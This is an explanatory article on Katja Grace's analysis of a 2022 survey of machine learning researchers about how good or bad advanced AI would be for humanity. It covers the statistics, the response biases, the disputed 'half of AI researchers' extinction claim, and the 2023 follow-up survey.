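# Katja Grace's 2023 analysis of how bad a future machine learning researchers expect

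## What were machine learning researchers asked in 2022, and who answered?

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* is a short AI Impacts post by Katja Grace, the organisation's lead researcher, published on 8 March 2023. It covers a single question from a survey of machine learning (ML) researchers the previous summer: how good or bad would very advanced artificial intelligence be for humanity in the long run? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The median of 5% on the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was already in circulation. Grace wanted to see the whole distribution behind that median, and the post consists mainly of charts that show every respondent's answer, one column per person.

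Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, started AI Impacts in 2014 to improve understanding of the likely effects of human-level AI among researchers, donors and policymakers. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff consider it part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, funded the research, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 survey and its 2023 successor. So the people who designed the survey already took AI risk seriously. They knew that researchers who shared their concern might be more willing to respond,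 and they tried to recruit in a way that guarded against this.

### A rerun of the 2016 survey

The 2022 survey was the second Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who worked at Oxford and Yale. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun wanted the second to be "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", as Grace put it in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). Almost all the questions stayed the same, and the five-outcome question kept its exact wording.

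Identical wording matters because phrasing can change the answers to questions of this kind, even when the substance is the same. The 2016 survey had already found a clear framing effect of this sort. Some respondents named the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of reaching some ability, while others gave the probability that it would do so within a fixed number of years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the two formats are logically equivalent, yet respondents who gave probabilities for a fixed number of years implied later dates.

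In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) questioned authors from the same two conferences but changed the definition of machine intelligence for newly contacted researchers. Under the new definition, machines needed to perform only "almost all" economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts warns in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the main public page on the 2022 survey, that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable for this reason.

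Grace added a few things in 2022, most importantly two questions that referred explicitly to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". She had come to think that the old question didn't make clear how bad "extremely bad" was meant to be.

### The five-outcome question

The question used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore arrives once such machines are possible, even if most employers still use people.

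This definition is stricter than the one in an earlier expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 team started from that definition, changed "most professions" to "all tasks", and added the condition of lower cost. Grace explained on the page for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that she feared people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance.

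The five-outcome question began, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then estimated how positive or negative its overall long-run impact on humanity would be by dividing 100% probability among five kinds of impact.

| Outcome | Example given to respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | Rapid growth in human flourishing |
| On balance good | None |
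| More or less neutral | None |
| On balance bad | None |
| Extremely bad | Human extinction |

The question assumes that HLMI will exist, so every answer is conditional on that, even for respondents who doubt it. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance that the outcome is "extremely bad" if it does. Their probability of an extremely bad outcome through HLMI is then 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. This is not their total estimate of danger from AI, because the question does not cover disasters from weaker AI systems in a world where HLMI never exists.

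The question also gives no date, and "the long run" has no stated end. A researcher who expected HLMI within fifteen years and one who expected it in two centuries could both write 5%. Reading an answer as a forecast for this century, or dividing it into a risk per year, would therefore be a mistake. The survey asked about the timing of HLMI in separate questions.

Extinction appears only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and respondents had no rule for where one category stopped and the next began. Someone who feared a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a collapse that left some survivors, could reasonably have counted it as extremely bad. Another respondent might have counted the tyranny as "on balance bad". An answer of 5% is therefore a probability for a class of outcomes that includes extinction, and each respondent decided what else belonged in it. Grace tried to find out what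 most people had included by adding two new questions about extinction.

### Who answered

The survey population was people who had published at least one paper in 2021 at either of two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They know the technology at first hand, but their expertise is in building and studying AI systems, not in forecasting. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also conceded that authors at these conferences might represent machine learning but not the wider field of AI.

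Only half of the 2021 authors were eligible, because another research team was also running a survey and the organisers split the authors at random between the two projects. AI Impacts then looked for email addresses in conference papers, other public data and records from earlier surveys, and contacted about 4,271 people.

The invitation described the topic broadly and did not mention AI risk, which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about that risk. Most invitations also offered money, and after some experimentation the team settled on $50 for people in the final round. Payment gives people with no particular interest in the future of AI a reason to respond, but neither measure could guarantee that respondents had similar views to the people who ignored the email.

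AI Impacts received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Of these respondents, 536 (73%) finished the survey. Grace and colleagues report 559 answers to the five-outcome question, so at least 23 people answered it but did not finish the survey. The charts in Grace's post therefore show answers from about 13% of the researchers contacted.

The same question received 355 answers in 2016, according to *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017). About three quarters of the people who agreed to take that survey got as far as the question. The 355 answers are three more than the 352 respondents the 2016 paper reports for the whole survey. Neither source explains the difference, but it does not affect any of the results.

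The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors, and roughly 22% of them answered the question, compared with 13% in 2022. The conferences had also grown a great deal by 2022, when AI Impacts wrote to more than two and a half times as many people despite having only half of the authors to draw on. Answers could therefore differ between the two surveys because researchers changed their minds, because new people entered the field, or because a different sort of person chose to respond.

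The survey was open from 12 June to 3 August 2022, so respondents answered it before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Grace's post came out the following March, when public interest in AI was far greater and many of its first readers would have had ChatGPT in mind. AI Impacts next asked researchers the question in October 2023.

### Who received which questions

The full list of questions was too long for any one person, so the team gave each participant a random selection. Everyone was asked the five-outcome question, but most of the others went to only some participants, so the number of answers varies a lot from question to question. The counts below come from Grace and colleagues.

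| Subject of the question in 2022 | Answers |
|---|---|
| Five long-run outcomes of HLMI | 559 |
| When HLMI will be feasible | 461 |
| How much society should prioritise AI safety research | 263 |
| When machines will be able to do every occupation | 202 |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 162 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 |

If chance alone decides who receives a question, those people should resemble the other respondents, apart from random variation. The researchers can then give two groups different versions of a question and treat a large gap between the answers as an effect of the wording. The one exception to fresh random selection in 2022 was for people who had taken part in the 2016 or 2019 surveys. They received the questions they had seen before, along with some extra ones, so that the team could compare the same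 individuals over time.

Results are less precise when fewer people answer a question. If half of them choose a certain response, the usual 95% margin of error on that half is about 4 percentage points in either direction with 559 answers, and about 8 with 149. These margins cover only chance variation, not the possibility that people who declined the survey held different views. The two extinction questions also went to different people. One person who thought a specific route to extinction more likely than extinction from AI in general would be contradicting themselves, but two separate groups can produce medians in that order without any individual making a mistake.

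### Median and mean

AI Impacts summarised the answers using the median and the mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed from lowest to highest. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents. The two can be far apart, as an example with five invented respondents shows.

| Respondent | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
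|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| E | 0% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 84% |
| **Median** | 20% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 26% | 29% | 16% | 9% | 20% |

In the last column the median is 5%, which is C's answer, because two people answered lower and two answered higher. The mean is 20%, mostly because E answered 84%. If E had answered 24%, the mean would fall to 8% and the median would not change. The median therefore gives a fair idea of what a respondent in the middle thinks, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. The mean includes every answer, but it can depend heavily on a few of them.

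Each person's probabilities add up to 100%, so the means do too. The medians in the example add up to only 76%, because the middle respondent can be a different person for each outcome. A row of medians therefore doesn't represent one typical researcher's forecast.

In Grace's charts, every respondent has a column of the same width, divided into bands in proportion to the five probabilities, so the share of the chart that an outcome covers equals its mean probability. The middle column of the chart that Grace sorted by the worst outcome shows the median for that outcome.

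## What does the full distribution show beyond the 5% median?

Respondents disagreed widely about the worst outcome. A quarter of them gave it no probability, nearly half gave it at least 10%, and about one in eleven gave it 50% or more. Grace's charts show this spread, but the median alone does not, because it would also be 5% if every respondent had answered 5%.

### How to read the charts

Each column represents one respondent, and the heights of its five coloured bands show that person's five probabilities. Grace first published a similar chart in 2017, with the 2016 respondents roughly in order of optimism. For the main chart in the 2023 AI Impacts post, she sorted the 2022 respondents by the probability they gave to "extremely bad", from lowest to highest. The black band for that outcome is missing from the first quarter of the columns. It reaches 5% at the middle column and 10% soon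 afterwards, and it fills at least half of each of the last 9% of columns.

With *n* respondents, each person's column takes up 1/*n* of the chart's width. Someone who gives an outcome probability *p* therefore adds *p*/*n* to the area of that outcome's band, and the band's total area is the mean probability. Grace warns that the charting software may have distorted some column widths or left out some columns, so the published percentages are more reliable than measurements taken from the chart.

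Another chart in the post orders the same people from most optimistic to most pessimistic overall. Grace and colleagues later sorted a similar chart of the 2023 answers by a weighted sum of the five probabilities. If the weights were 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, from the best outcome to the worst, someone who put 50% on each extreme would score 0, the same as someone who put 100% on "more or less neutral", and the chart would place them side by side. Many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones, so a single scale from optimist to pessimist doesn't describe them well.

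### Five medians and five means

The main AI Impacts page on the survey lists the medians and means for 2022, along with the means for 2016.

| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Change in mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 27% | −3 |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% | −4 |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | −2 |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% | +3 |
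| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 9% | +5 |
| **Sum** | 60% | 99% | 100% | |

The 2022 means don't add up to exactly 100%, but only because of rounding. The medians add up to 60% because they don't all come from the same respondent.

For every outcome, a minority of respondents gave a far higher probability than most did, so every median in the table is below its mean. The gap is widest for the two extreme outcomes, at 14 points for "extremely good" and 9 points for "extremely bad".

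For the worst outcome, the mean is almost three times the median. Answers could be at most five points below the 5% median but up to 95 points above it, and some were far above it. Zhang and colleagues found the same skew in their 2019 survey, with a median of 2% and a mean of 7% for the worst outcome.

### From 0% to more than half

The published percentages divide the 2022 respondents into four groups. The head counts below apply those percentages to the 559 answers.

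| Probability given to "extremely bad" | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 140 |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% | 151 |
| At least 10% but below 50% | 39% | 218 |
| 50% or more | 9% | 50 |

Someone who answered 0% may not have considered the worst outcome impossible. In the AI Impacts questionnaire, all five boxes started at 0%, so anyone who divided the full 100% among the other four recorded 0% for the worst outcome without typing it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, Grace writes that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this hardly affects the summary figures. If every 0% had been 0.1%, the median would still be 5% and the mean would rise by 0.025 percentage points.

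It would matter much more if 5% just meant "very unlikely", but Grace doubts that it does. Someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would more naturally choose 0% or 1% than 5%. She adds that we would then also have to suspect that answers of 10% or even 50% meant something tiny. She makes this argument about the extinction questions, but it applies equally well here, because nearly half of the respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more.

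A few different answers could have changed the median, the survey's best-known result, from 5% to 10%. The median of 559 answers is the 280th, and about 268 people answered 10% or more, so another dozen such answers would have been enough. A dozen people are about 2% of the sample, well within the margin of error of 4 percentage points. People also tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

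The mean depends heavily on the 9% of respondents at the top. They would account for 4.5 of its 14 points if they had all answered exactly 50%, and 9 points if they had all answered 100%, so their share of the mean is between about a third and two thirds. The other 91% account for the remaining 5 to 9.5 points, an average answer of roughly 5.5% to 10%. Without the most worried respondents, the mean would be considerably lower, but probably still above 5%.

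### The rise since 2016

Grace thought the most notable change was "the new big black bar of doom at the end" of the chart. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 (about 11 of 355) to 9% in 2022 (about 50 of 559).

These are small groups, so chance might have produced the difference. The standard error of the rise, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

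√(0.03 × 0.97 / 355 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 559) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, which puts the rise at 6 points, give or take 3. If the true share had stayed the same, random sampling would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time.

The calculation doesn't account for a change in who chose to respond. If only 3% of the 4,271 people contacted in 2022 held such a pessimistic view, that would be about 128 people, and 50 of them would have had to answer the question. Their response rate would have been 39%, compared with about 12% for everyone else. Self-selection would need to be very strong to explain the whole rise, but weaker self-selection could explain part of it.

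This group may also account for most of the increase in the mean from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022. If its members gave an average of 70% in both years, which is only an assumption, they contributed 2.1 points of the mean in 2016 and 6.3 points in 2022, a difference of 4.2 points. This would also explain how the mean could rise while the median stayed at 5%. The mean was back at 9% in 2023.

Grace and colleagues report that the median probability respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the mean fell by only 3 points. The typical respondent in 2022 was much less hopeful about an extremely good future than the typical respondent in 2016, but not noticeably more afraid of an extremely bad one.

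### 31% on bad outcomes, 50% on good ones

Grace adds the means for the two bad outcomes and concludes that researchers "put 31% of their credence on AI making the world markedly worse". Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability. She can add the means, though not medians, because the average of everyone's total for the two outcomes equals the sum of the two averages.

The word "markedly" is more doubtful. Of the 31 percentage points, 17 come from "on balance bad", which had no example attached and could include a future only somewhat worse than the present. Grace can reply that respondents had a "more or less neutral" option for small effects, so anything they called bad was presumably worse than that. Even so, "worse" would have been safer than "markedly worse". The 31% is also an average across people who disagreed strongly. The 9% of respondents who gave the worst outcome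 the highest probabilities account for between 4.5 and 9 of the 31 points through their answers on that outcome alone.

Adding the two good outcomes in the same way gives 50%, a total that Grace's post doesn't state. In 2016 the totals were 57% for good outcomes and 23% for bad ones. The average respondent still considered a good outcome more likely in 2022, but the ratio had fallen from about 2.5 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than flourishing is good could accept all of these numbers and still want AI development to stop.

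The AI Impacts post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers drew very different conclusions from the charts. One commenter called the results "shocking" and said that people in the field agreed their work was fairly likely to lead to an extinction-level catastrophe. Another replied that the graphs showed no such consensus and that the median researcher still considered the field a net positive.

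The reply is right about consensus, since more than half of the respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 10%. Its claim about the median researcher is harder to check, because the five medians don't show how any one person weighed good outcomes against bad ones. Grace and colleagues published a direct count for 2023, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

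### What "median 5%" does not mean

Grace warns against taking "median 5%" to mean that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, which she says would be "much less alarming". The mistake is a real one. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on a widely read blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes the 2016 survey as one of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". (The 1,634 were the people contacted, most of whom never answered.)

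A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more, though most of them still thought it unlikely. If instead 5% of researchers had been certain of disaster and the other 95% had ruled it out, the median would have been 0%.

If "expect" means giving an outcome at least a 50% chance, 3% of respondents expected an extremely bad outcome in 2016 and 9% did in 2022. Misreading the 5% median as the share of researchers who expect such an outcome therefore overstates that share for 2016 and understates it for 2022. In both years, it leaves out the much larger group who saw a smaller but serious risk.

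### What respondents meant by "extremely bad"

Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "extremely bad", so Grace added the two extinction questions in 2022. Both asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but named different causes.

| Cause named in the question | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% |

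This order is odd, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts offers two explanations. The difference may be noise, since different people answered the two questions. Or respondents may have used the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. An AI that escapes human control is a well-known story, whereas "future AI advances" doesn't bring any particular disaster to mind.

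Noise alone could easily explain the 2022 result. When the results came out, Grace noted that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, where a few answers can move it to either figure. The means were also fairly close, at 15.7% for AI advances in general and 20.5% for loss of control. That 4.8-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7, so it is within the range that chance would often produce.

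But the same order appeared again in 2023, when many more people answered. 47% of respondents gave at least 10% to the general question and 51% did so for the one about control, which was enough to put the medians at 5% and 10% again. The repeated pattern makes chance alone a less convincing explanation. A modest effect of the wording seems more likely, and the medians make it look bigger than it is.

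These medians were similar to the 5% on the original question, so Grace guessed in 2023 that "a lot of the extremely bad bucket" referred to disasters on the level of human extinction. She reasoned that if respondents had mostly been thinking of lesser disasters, their answers should have dropped sharply once the question specified extinction or something similar, but they did not drop. In their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that the results "might suggest" the same thing.

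The comparison is imperfect because the original question told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, while the extinction questions had no such condition and also covered less advanced AI. The means are also inconsistent. Extinction-level outcomes should be part of the "extremely bad" category, yet their mean probabilities of 15.7% and 20.5% are higher than the 14% for the whole category. People may give a higher number when they consider one disaster by itself than when they divide 100% among five possibilities. The results are good evidence that respondents had very severe outcomes in mind, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how much of the category was something less than extinction.

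The answers also don't separate extinction from disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Someone who gives 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment writes the same 10% as someone who gives 10% to extinction alone. Grace explains in the 2025 FAQ that she and her colleagues deliberately kept the wording broad because they were interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people remained alive.

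In the same FAQ she says that the share for literal extinction may be low. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in the optional comment boxes, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about those than about extinction. This evidence is anecdotal, and people may write about the risks they find most interesting or urgent even if they don't think them the most probable. It also doesn't contradict her 2023 guess, which included other disasters as bad as extinction.

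Grace thinks the distinction between extinction and disempowerment is unimportant for many purposes, since either would be a catastrophe. But she accepts that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary if many respondents had something else in mind, especially because the two words may make people think of different causes. For example, a plague designed with the help of AI could kill everyone without any machine taking power, while people could survive but become powerless by gradually handing decisions over to machines.

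## Was "half of AI researchers" an accurate report of the results?

In spring 2023, several well-known writers told large audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. They took the figure from the 2022 survey, in which about half of the 162 people who answered one question gave a probability of 10% or more. But that question also covered disasters short of extinction, and the respondents were a small part of the field.

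### Three versions of the claim

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology. They gave a talk on AI to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and released it as a podcast on 24 March 2023. The first takeaway on the podcast's page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that humans "will go extinct from their inability to control AI".

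The same month, Harris and Raskin published an essay in *The New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) quotes their claim that "half of those surveyed" put the probability of "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment) from future AI systems" at 10% or higher.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an article for TIME, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) imagined an asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least that chance, and later in the article wrote "half of all AI researchers".

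These were only the most prominent uses of the survey. AI Impacts lists ten works that cite it, five of them in *The New York Times*.

### Which question gave "half"?

Three questions in the 2022 survey could lie behind the claim, and their results are easy to mix up.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 559 | 5% | 48% |
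| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Under half |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 10% | About half |

The summary in Harris and Raskin's talk matches the question about control, except that they leave out disempowerment and so present every answer as an estimate of extinction alone.

The *New York Times* essay includes disempowerment but leaves out the loss of control, so its description reads like the general question about AI advances. The median answer to that question was 5%, so at most 74 of the 149 people who answered it, just under half, can have given 10% or more.

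Tegmark left out disempowerment and the loss of control. He linked to the AI Impacts page, which gives both the 48% and the 10% median, so he could have meant either. If he meant the 48%, he replaced "extremely bad" with the example that followed it.

In her first summary, in August 2022, Grace gave the 48% under the five-outcome question and reported the medians for the two extinction questions separately.

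### Were 149 and 162 answers too few?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, called the claim false in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She asked *The New York Times* and TIME to publish corrections. Her main objection was that only 149 people (20% of respondents) had answered one extinction question and 162 (22%) the other. Each group was under 4% of the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted.

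She also quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or higher. The median was 10%, so the true count is probably slightly above 81, but this doesn't affect the argument. Weiss-Blatt thought it "quite a stretch" to treat 81 people as representing half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers.

The figure of under 4% combines two very different steps. For the question about control,

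17.3% responded × 22.0% of respondents answered this question ≈ 3.8% of those contacted.

People chose whether to respond, so the first step could have left a group with unusual views. The second step was mostly random. Grace replies in AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ that her team deliberately sent most questions to only a fraction of respondents, and that few people skipped a question they saw. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. If that was true of the two extinction questions in 2022, at most about 35 people saw one of them and left it blank.

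Random assignment makes a result less precise but doesn't push it in either direction. For a share of one half among 162 answers, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points. The share among all respondents was therefore probably between 42% and 58%. The size of the field hardly affects this margin, which would be almost the same for a random sample of 162 from 4,271 people or from 400,000. The number of answers is therefore a weak objection to "about half". It is a better objection to the way Harris and Raskin introduced the figure in their talk, as the view of half of "over 700 top academics and researchers". A listener would have pictured some 350 worried people, not about 80.

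Grace says in her reply that nearly everyone who took the survey answered some version of the extinction question. That was true in 2023, when 95% did, but not in 2022, when 42% of respondents gave 311 answers across the two versions.

### People who left the survey early

Grace also argues that drop-out can barely have affected the results, because 95% of respondents finished the survey. This figure is from 2023 too. In 2022, only 73% finished, and 179 of the 738 respondents never answered the five-outcome question.

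If all 179 would have given the worst outcome less than 10%, the share giving it 10% or more would fall from 48% to about 36% (about 268 of 738). The median would fall to roughly the 190th-lowest of the 559 actual answers, which was above 0% but may have been below 5%. If all 179 would instead have given 10% or more, the share would rise to 61%.

Neither extreme is likely. According to Grace and colleagues, 711 respondents answered questions about when AI would reach various milestones, so at least 152 people started those questions but never answered the one about long-run impact. Each milestone question required three pairs of years and probabilities, and many people may have got tired of them. Some may also have left when they saw a question that mentioned human extinction. In 2023 respondents could not skip the five-outcome question and continue, so anyone who objected to it had to leave.

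If everyone who finished the 2022 survey answered the five-outcome question, only 23 people dropped out after answering it. Drop-out is a much larger source of uncertainty in the 2022 results than Grace's 2023 figures suggest, but most of it came before respondents had said anything about how bad the future might be.

### People who never responded

The bigger uncertainty is about the 83% who did not respond. When a reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether worried researchers might be more likely to take part, Grace (2023) thought this was possible but expected only a small effect. One reason was that the invitation was vague, and even the opening page AI Impacts wrote for the survey described only "a study of progress in artificial intelligence". She also said that in 2016 her team had compared the demographics of respondents with those of a random group of non-respondents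 and found no great difference.

That comparison is useful but indirect, since two people of the same age and seniority can disagree completely about AI risk. Grace also doubted that the $50 payment had raised the response rate much. But in 2023 the team offered payment to one pilot group and not to another, and the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate.

Some recipients might also have recognised AI Impacts or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022 Grace sent versions of the invitation with different logos or no logo, and before reminders each version had a response rate of 8% or 9%. She changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't consider this a careful experiment.

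Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond in 2023. But seniority had little effect on how respondents judged the worst outcome, so a shortage of senior people wouldn't change the result much, and it would matter more if the survey drew too many people who wanted to be heard on AI risk.

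The best evidence against a large effect of that kind also comes from 2023. Grace looked only at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about AI risk is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This supports the 5% median better than it supports "half", because the share of people who give at least 10% can change a good deal without changing the median.

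A calculation shows how strong self-selection would have to be. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10%, and let *r* be how many times as likely such people were to respond as everyone else. Their share of everyone contacted is then

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

The table applies this to the 48% on the five-outcome question, which 559 of the 4,271 people contacted answered.

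| How many times as likely worried researchers were to respond | Their share of everyone contacted | Their response rate | Response rate of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 13% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 24% | 27% | 9% |

If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, 48% of respondents would mean about 24% of the field, and worried researchers would be 2.4 times as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The largest demographic difference that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 was smaller. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, or about 1.6 times as common among non-respondents. It would be surprising if opinions on a subject that the invitation didn't mention affected who responded much more than where people work.

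A ratio of 1.5 is easier to believe, and it would still make "half of AI researchers" wrong. The bias could also go the other way. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others. Even if the ratio were three, about a quarter of researchers would have seen at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

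### Funders and the researchers' own views

Weiss-Blatt also objected to the people behind the survey. Most of AI Impacts' money came from organisations concerned about AI risk or connected with effective altruism. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, had pledged up to $250,000 for the 2022 survey but never paid because FTX went bankrupt. She compared the team's work on AI safety to research on vaccine safety by the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

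Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor. Much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce non-response bias. She finds it odd to think a team would spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results to please its funders.

This is a reasonable answer about donors, but it doesn't address Weiss-Blatt's second point, that the researchers had strong views of their own. She quotes Grace as writing that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". People with such views can make biased choices without pressure from a funder.

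Those choices had some limits in 2022. The five-outcome question kept its 2016 wording, and AI Impacts published the anonymised answers, which Weiss-Blatt used for her own analysis. She also thought it no coincidence that the survey hadn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but one published the results in 2025. All this makes it hard to argue that the team invented or distorted the answers it received, though it doesn't rule out bias in who responded or in how the original questions were framed.

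### Did researchers knowingly do harm?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the longest argument was about the morality of AI research. One commenter thought almost all machine learning researchers now understood that they might be "the baddies" and accused them of continuing anyway for reasons such as curiosity, wealth or status. Others wanted to stigmatise the field, press for a global moratorium, or help researchers move to other work.

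Another commenter replied that most researchers don't consider their own work dangerous, and that most of them are right. This commenter compared blaming all of them to blaming nuclear missiles on an engineer who tests car designs in a wind tunnel, because both involve aerodynamics. The first commenter answered that nobody knows which research will turn out to matter, and that clever people are good at finding reasons why their own part is harmless. A third argued that a worried researcher achieves nothing by leaving, because someone who cares less about safety will take the job.

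The survey can't show whether respondents think their own work is dangerous, because the five-outcome question was about the impact of HLMI. Someone could give an extremely bad outcome a 20% chance and believe that their research makes it less likely or has no effect on it. Even the claim that almost all researchers see the danger goes too far, since a quarter of respondents put the worst outcome at 0%. In the same survey, 69% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, which doesn't suggest indifference.

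### A more accurate wording

The best-supported version of the claim uses the question that everyone was asked: "In 2022, 48% of the 559 machine learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run impact, such as human extinction." A report of this figure should also include the median answer of 5% and the 17% response rate.

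A writer who wants to mention loss of control can use the other result: "About half of the 162 researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

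## Did later surveys and other wordings give the same picture?

AI Impacts repeated the five-outcome question in October 2023. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Other teams have asked researchers and forecasters about similar dangers, but with different wordings, time limits and samples, so their results are hard to compare directly.

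### The October 2023 survey

The 2023 survey covered researchers who had published in six venues, four more than in 2022. Grace and colleagues had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Of these, 2,704 answered the five-outcome question, nearly five times as many as the year before. The 2023 figures below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

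| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The probability of the worst outcome fell, and most of the difference went to the neutral and mildly good outcomes. The combined probability of the two bad outcomes fell only from 31% to 27%.

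Chance can't explain the fall from 48% to 38%, because the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 4.5 points. The new venues don't seem to explain it either. Grace and colleagues report that the 58% of participants who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, but the detailed comparison in their paper covers only the dates people gave for AI milestones. The dates for HLMI differed by about three months. This makes a large difference of opinion about danger less likely, but it doesn't directly test whether there was one.

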